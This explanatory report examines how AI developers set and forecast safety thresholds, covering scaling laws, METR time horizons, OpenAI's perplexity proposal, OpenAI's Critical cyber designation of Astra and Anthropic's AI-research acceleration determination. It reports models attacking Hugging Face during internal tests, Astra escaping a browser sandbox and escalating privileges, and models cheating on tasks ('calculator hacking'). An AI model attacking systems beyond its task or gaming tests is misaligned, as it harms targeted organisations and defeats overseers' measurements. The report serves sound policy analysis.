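The formula leaves out the time a company needs to respond. A model just below the line at one test will reach the threshold by the next, so the warning may come only once the model is already dangerous. That is acceptable if the company has safeguards ready or is willing to stop using the model at once. Otherwise, it has to add the response time to Δ. If testing and building safeguards together take three months, Δ becomes nine months, and the line drops from 9.4 hours to about 5.6.

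The formula also assumes steady growth, whereas a company may replace its model with a much better one overnight. The company can handle such jumps by testing each new model before anyone uses it, if it is willing to wait for the results. A harder problem is that a model's horizon may not show how dangerous it is. The Frontier Model Forum's report notes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark will translate into real-world ability. A model with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks might be harmless in biology, and a model with a ten-hour horizon might be dangerous in hacking.

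Uncertainty about the doubling time is a reason to set a lower threshold. Suppose a company expects a doubling time of four months but gives a 10% chance to three months or less. If it faces the nine-to-one ratio of harms from the January forecast of network break-ins, it should use three months in the formula.

### Acting when a capability can't be ruled out

A company can also treat a threshold as crossed before it has shown that the model has the capability. In this precautionary crossing, the company puts the safeguards in place because it can't rule the capability out. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic anticipated that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a long time, even if a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold.

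In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the judgement of experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

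OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the higher "Critical" level. Even though the finding was provisional, it led OpenAI to immediately pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitor every use of the model as an agent, and restrict access to networks and tools.

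*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, observes that the framework set out specific responses to High capabilities but not yet to Critical ones. This left OpenAI not well prepared to act on an early warning of Critical capabilities, since a warning is less useful if staff still have to work out how to respond. Anthropic addressed this problem in its 2023 policy by promising to define each safety level before training models at the level below it.

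OpenAI kept testing Astra during August. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it found a way to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

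The precaution therefore put stricter controls in place 25 days before the designation. In the terms of the formula, OpenAI was guarding against the gap between what its tests had shown and what Astra could already do, not forecasting Astra's later growth. We can infer little from one correct warning about how often such warnings are wrong, and OpenAI itself gathered the evidence that confirmed this one.

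Earlier classifications show how little time a company can have between one threshold and the next. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that its o3 and o4-mini models were below High in every category it tracked. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and six months later it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical. A company that tested every six months and began work on Critical safeguards only when a model reached High would have had six months to finish them.

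### False alarms and late ones

Even when a warning is correct, acting on it delays staff while they bring their work up to the new standard. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of that wait, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads." Precaution also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much as the monitored models do, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report.

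Safeguards also burden customers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Cyber defenders also had to wait, because only a small group of testers had access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities at first. If Astra had not been Critical, OpenAI would have withheld these tools from defenders for no good reason.

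The total of these losses is hard to estimate. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it would have lost some of that time even without the finding about Astra. Other models also used most of the computing capacity that Astra lost.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence on the harm caused by acting late. Profile names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two models involved, and OpenAI had assessed that model as High, not Critical. It attacked a real company during an internal test, and OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI says that retrospective tests suggest the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards, but its rules did not require them for internal testing of this model. An earlier warning about Critical capabilities would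 not have helped, because the threshold for requiring safeguards in development was too high.

In the illustration, one wrong doubling time made the alarm late and left the model unprotected for about two and a half months, while the other made it early and put safeguards in place 14 months before they were needed. By this rough comparison, the late alarm is the worse mistake if a month without protection does more than about five and a half times as much harm as a month of unneeded safeguards. That ratio seems easy to exceed for a capability that could cause a catastrophe. The early mistake is also easier to correct, because the company can relax its safeguards when the next test shows that progress is slower than expected. If the alarm is late, an attack may happen before the next test, and nobody can undo it.

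False alarms may still weaken an alert threshold over time, because each one gives the company a reason to raise it. Google's framework allows this after a model has reached the threshold, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks remain acceptable. Sometimes this will be the right decision, since the original threshold may have been too low. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training if an alarm went off before the next level's safeguards were ready. If it then found the alarm too cautious, it could resume only after building new tests and publishing a revised policy. Such a pause makes an alarm harder to dismiss, but it also gives the people waiting to resume training a strong reason to decide that the alarm was false.

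## How accurate are the forecasts behind these numbers?

A company can only set sensible warning thresholds if it knows how far off its forecasts tend to be. Before a large training run, AI developers can often closely forecast the model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Their forecasts of benchmark scores, such as the share of programming problems a model solves, are less reliable. Real-world ability, such as whether a model can break into a company's network, is the hardest of the three to forecast, and most safety thresholds concern this kind of ability.

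### Why loss is the easiest to predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 matches the average uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

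Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation, which makes it well suited to a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training compute and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The curve is smooth partly because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out. A benchmark usually gives credit only for a whole correct answer. If a problem has ten steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the problem 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

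OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method only works if smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. So it can't forecast when a model will first solve a problem that no earlier model has solved, which is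 often what a safety team wants to know.

Even loss forecasts become less reliable when they extend far beyond the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to several separate samples of small training runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the constant c varied widely. The quality of the fit also depended on how thoroughly they tuned the small models' settings. With 4 configurations per model size they saw no scaling law, and they got an accurate one only with 256.

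A small invented example shows how the errors grow. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The second improvement is a fifth smaller than the first. If improvements keep shrinking at that rate, another ten-thousandfold increase in compute gives a loss of about 0.631. If noise had made the third measurement 0.83, the same method would give about 0.706, so an error of 0.01 in one run would change the forecast by about 0.075. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 shows that a developer can keep such errors small, but OpenAI had to build its training methods around predictability to do so.

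### From loss to benchmark scores

A developer who forecasts the loss correctly still has to work out what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to extrapolate, or had no trend.

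The curve can also depend on details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one research group's models showed a clean scaling law, while another group's scores rose and fell. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on other people's data and caution that better techniques may overcome some of these problems.

Forecasting methods have since improved somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens, which the usual method averages into one number. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a widely used type of scaling law. That is good enough to help someone plan a product, but a low average can hide large errors on the tasks that matter for safety. A method that was exactly right on 64 tasks and missed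 the other two by 60 percentage points each would have a mean error of 1.8 points.

Scores also become less informative with age, even if the model stays the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) used models' past scores to predict their scores on newer questions. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the old score aged from one month to twelve. Across 12 other benchmarks, using only the latest year's score cut the error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. A company that tests every six months therefore loses some accuracy between tests even if its models don't improve.

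### Forecasting rare harmful behaviour

A behaviour too rare to appear in tests can still cause harm after release. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find nothing. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse forecasts.

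Across all settings, forecasts for the worst query came that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time. The forecasts assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, so they don't cover attackers who study a model and adapt.

OpenAI has tried forecasting a new model's behaviour from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an existing model, had the new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these counts with the new model's actual behaviour. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual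 material, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which covers only this kind of content, was right 54% of the time.

The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much more common than others in every model, so even a crude forecast can put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose results the researchers had not seen when they fixed their forecasts, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

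In its largest miss, the team predicted that a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how tools behave. Engineers can work on those differences, but a company using the method today can't know in advance which forecasts will be far too low. OpenAI has started using these simulations in its safety review before release, alongside targeted tests and attempts to break the model.

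### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, the most predictable of these quantities, in safety rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which disclosed how well the company's models predict its internal code. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. It said developers should show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold, and called perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for these thresholds.

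The essay gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the average loss. The second column converts it, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
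| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. Developers have tracked it since the earliest GPT models, whereas models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, which then can't be used to compare them. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods that a limit on compute would miss. Because developers can forecast loss before a run, they could often tell in advance whether the run would exceed an agreed limit.

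The least reliable step is inferring danger from perplexity. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels, and that he doesn't know what the next ones will be. A developer might therefore forecast correctly that its next model will reach 0.69 without knowing whether that model could design a pathogen. The forecasting error of 0.075 in the invented example would also be about a third of the whole drop from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics results, which is 0.23.

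Perplexity also doesn't measure the capabilities developers add after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models.

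Results from different companies may also not be directly comparable, because developers can divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which it described as close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. These two results are directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would remove the effect of tokenization differences.

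The models' training data would still differ. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but stress that this holds only when the training data stay the same. In the 2025 study by Lourie, Hu and Cho, the choice of test text changed which of two training datasets seemed better for a question-answering task. One of the two test texts was computer code, as OpenAI's is. MAI-2's score therefore doesn't show that it is as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol.

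OpenAI's plan avoids part of this difficulty by tying the first threshold to monitoring. Altman and Brockman argue that more capable models have become harder to monitor, so developers should have to show that they can monitor a model's behaviour before going further. Developers could follow such a rule without predicting which dangerous ability will appear, but they would need a number at which to stop and a test of whether monitoring is good enough. OpenAI has proposed neither. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also didn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it.

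Outsiders can't easily check the perplexity figures either, because they come from OpenAI's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

### Forecasters have missed in both directions

People who forecast AI progress directly, without a scaling law, have also made large errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores.

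One surprise is weak evidence about calibration, and people are more likely to talk about a big miss than an accurate forecast. But the institute reported the same tendency in 2026, when it said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that described very rapid progress towards AI that automates AI research. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it had forecast were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development forecast for twelve months ahead would take about eighteen months. The group graded its own work, but it had little reason to understate its accuracy.

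A company therefore can't correct its forecasts by always moving the expected date earlier or always later. It would need a long record of one group's forecasts on similar questions, and AI forecasters have had only a few years to build one.

### Eleven months or two years

Many forecasts of real-world ability extrapolate METR's time horizons. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. Both estimates come from the same kind of test, so they differ mainly because they cover different years.

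Suppose a company wants to know when AI will reach a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. It starts from 12 hours, roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching 160 hours takes log₂(160/12), or about 3.7 doublings, which is 11 months at the faster rate and 24 months at the slower one. If the company plans for 24 months and the faster rate continues, AI will reach 160 hours 13 months earlier than the company planned.

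The starting point is uncertain too. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, passing a task without doing it as intended. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Another way of handling the same runs gave 71 hours.

| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Time to 160 hours, doubling every 89 days | Time to 160 hours, doubling every 196 days |
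|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 11 months | 25 months |
| 71 hours | 3.4 months | 7.5 months |
| Over 270 hours | Already reached | Already reached |

How cheating is scored makes more difference here than which trend is used. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. Counting cheating as failure is the lenient choice for a safety threshold, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

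METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are very rough, and more runs of the same test won't make them reliable. A company with a 160-hour threshold would need a new test to find out whether a model had crossed it.

### Which forecasts can carry a threshold

A forecast of loss is good enough to trigger a decision if the company keeps its training data and test text fixed and has checked its earlier forecasts against results. For example, it could agree not to start a run with a predicted log-perplexity below 0.70 until it has tested its latest model and prepared its safeguards. It would probably know in time whether the rule applied. Choosing 0.70 would still be a judgement about danger that no forecast supports, so the company could use the threshold to decide when to test, but not to show that a model at 0.71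 is safe.

A company can rely somewhat more on a benchmark forecast when it has seen smooth progress on that test and smaller models already succeed occasionally. If the smaller models always fail, a forecast that the new model will fail too is weak evidence, and the company should test the new model directly.

A forecast of a rare behaviour can help show that a model meets a limit if the forecast is below the limit by more than the method's known error. Suppose a company will tolerate a certain behaviour in at most 100 of every 100,000 replies. If the method has previously been off by a factor of 21, the company would need a forecast below about 5 to have some confidence of staying under the limit. A forecast of 50 would be a reason to run more tests. For a behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, the tolerable rate may be so low that no current method can forecast the behaviour with enough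 margin.

Time-horizon trends and expert predictions are too uncertain to justify delaying tests, but they can help a company decide how soon to test. If the forecast range is 11 to 24 months, the company should have its new tests ready well before month 11. If a model's time horizon might already be over 270 hours, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company should start testing now.

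## How did Anthropic come to declare a threshold met on the basis of a forecast?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, the point at which AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold concerns how fast the company is progressing as well as what any one model can do. But the declaration depends on a good forecast, and Anthropic has published very little of this one.

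### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, the growth of effective compute. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

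The lower level describes a job, so Anthropic could in principle give a model a junior researcher's assignments for a few months and see how it did. Acceleration is harder to attribute to a model because a company also speeds up when it hires people, buys chips or has a good idea. To know how much AI contributed, the company has to estimate how fast it would have gone without AI.

Anthropic nevertheless chose acceleration for the single threshold in its February 2026 rewrite. The threshold described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

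The two readings can give very different answers because steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to run, still limit how fast the whole project can go. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On the productivity reading, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold months before it declared the threshold met.

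*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the wording that applied by November 2026. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled pace of improvement across its models. Anthropic measures this doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

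The years 2018 to 2024 gave everyone the same period to measure against. A pace "without AI" never happened, so Anthropic has to estimate it. Even the "observe" half of the rule therefore depends partly on a prediction.

### Sixteen people and a set of saturated tests

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the 2025 levels. It added that ruling the level out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so the safety work no longer depended entirely on a close judgment about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

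Anthropic relied on subjective judgement because models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the judgement in the February Risk Report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no".

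METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied on its own later tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, neither of which was available to Anthropic when it made the judgement. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for measures that would give earlier warning.

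Anthropic published one candidate, its R&D Automation Index, in September. The index uses ratings by Claude models to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

That is a steep rise, but a share of work doesn't convert directly into a speedup. If the 26% had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

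Forecasting from the index is also risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) If the share went from 1% to 26% in six months, a straight line through those two points reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches 92%. The 26% can also be seen as both a commercial success and a warning sign. According to Mowshowitz, the critic Nathan Calvin put it on a list of Anthropic's questionable conduct, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this item and several others were ordinary business.

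### "Less than a factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covered February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but "with noticeably less conviction", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) put it, because models had now saturated its best task-based tests too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI, but thought AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

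In the less reassuring private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate of the factor was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

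"Less than 2" correctly describes 1.97, but it misleads readers about how close the estimate was to 2. If the estimate had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, which seems modest for a quantity this hard to measure, there would be about a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate ran high, which would lower this chance somewhat. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

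### What METR found

METR published two documents on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) mainly concluded that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold" by then, which is METR's name for the doubling itself. These findings are consistent because faster research can be a sign of future danger even when the current models don't pose a catastrophic risk. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people, with only some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

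"Plausibly" is weaker than it may sound in a news report. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. But after reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, METR employee Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and forecasts of a future model's results. It also interviewed about 15 people and learned when each internal model had become available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can speed up research long before the public hears of it. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information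 it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measurement compared how fast a capability index rose before and after October 2025. The index is Anthropic's version of one developed by Epoch AI, and it combines scores from many benchmarks. Three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026 made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
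|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August report, from one leading indicator | 1.97 times |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, October 2026 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range below it comes from different assumptions about how difficult the index's tasks are relative to one another. Turning test scores into a rate of progress requires such an assumption, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

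The comparison period could also make the recent increase look larger than it is. METR compared recent progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa reports METR's warning that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. This matters more for the threshold than for METR's own question, because Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* extended progress without AI.

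METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause.

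METR's two central estimates show why people could agree on the data and still disagree about the threshold. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Its current pace is therefore only about 1.7 times what it would have been without AI. If Anthropic's policy also requires a doubling relative to the pace without AI, and AI's share stays at 80%, the company would need to move at about 2.7 times its old pace. METR's range includes that pace, but its central estimate is clearly below it.

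Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

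Publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk helping competitors much more than publishing its size. Anthropic could have included the 1.97 figure in its public August report without revealing any method. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

### Three versions of a prospectus

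Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked. Companies that do this must file a prospectus warning investors of important risks. Zinner examined how Anthropic's warning about AI research changed over two weeks.

On 26 October Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and the amended prospectus said that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR's documents came out three days later.

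In the system card for Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's tests and risks dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic also did not consider the model to have met the threshold by the other route, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The next day Anthropic filed its second amendment. It wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

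The system card covers Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus covers the whole company, including models that don't exist yet. Anthropic already had unreleased models that were more capable than anything the public could use. A developer can also be below a threshold now and expect to cross it soon. But Anthropic's wording is odd, because it wrote that it "has met" a threshold when it meant that it expected a doubling. Its policy permits this by treating an expected doubling as meeting the threshold.

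When OpenAI took its precaution with Astra in August, further tests of that model could resolve the doubt within weeks, but testing Mythos 5.2 can't resolve the doubt about Anthropic's forecast.

The determination appeared on the day Anthropic set a price range for its shares, which valued the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The sale could have influenced the decision in either direction. A company whose research is doubling in speed may attract investors, but a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus risks being sued. We can't judge from either motive whether the forecast is right. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

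### What followed from the determination

No training stopped automatically, because the February rewrite had dropped Anthropic's promise to pause. The policy instead describes measures the company plans to have in place. The most distinctive is "eyes on everything", under which Anthropic would record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and internal tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The policy lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

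Some of this work was already under way with its own deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company met its goal for testing safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated system with outside participants on 24 pairings, each of a question and a safeguard against biological weapons. The system won 23 and matched the best human submission in the other. It took a day or two, while people had needed weeks or months.

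Anthropic retired the alignment goal on 19 October, three weeks before the determination. It had used interpretability in its recent assessments, but had challenged its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data, because the reviews had found nothing that its other checks missed. Anthropic may have good reasons for each of these changes, but the goal it gave up had a deadline and covered the kind of work that the threshold calls for.

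In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Amodei described larger steps in an essay on AI legislation published on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the essay, reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The determination that the threshold had been met may have contributed, but the stated reasons would have justified a delay without it.

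Anthropic has also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. This rule addresses acceleration directly, because it gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's three latest internal models finished training between July and October, so a wait of that length would probably have been longer than the gaps between them.

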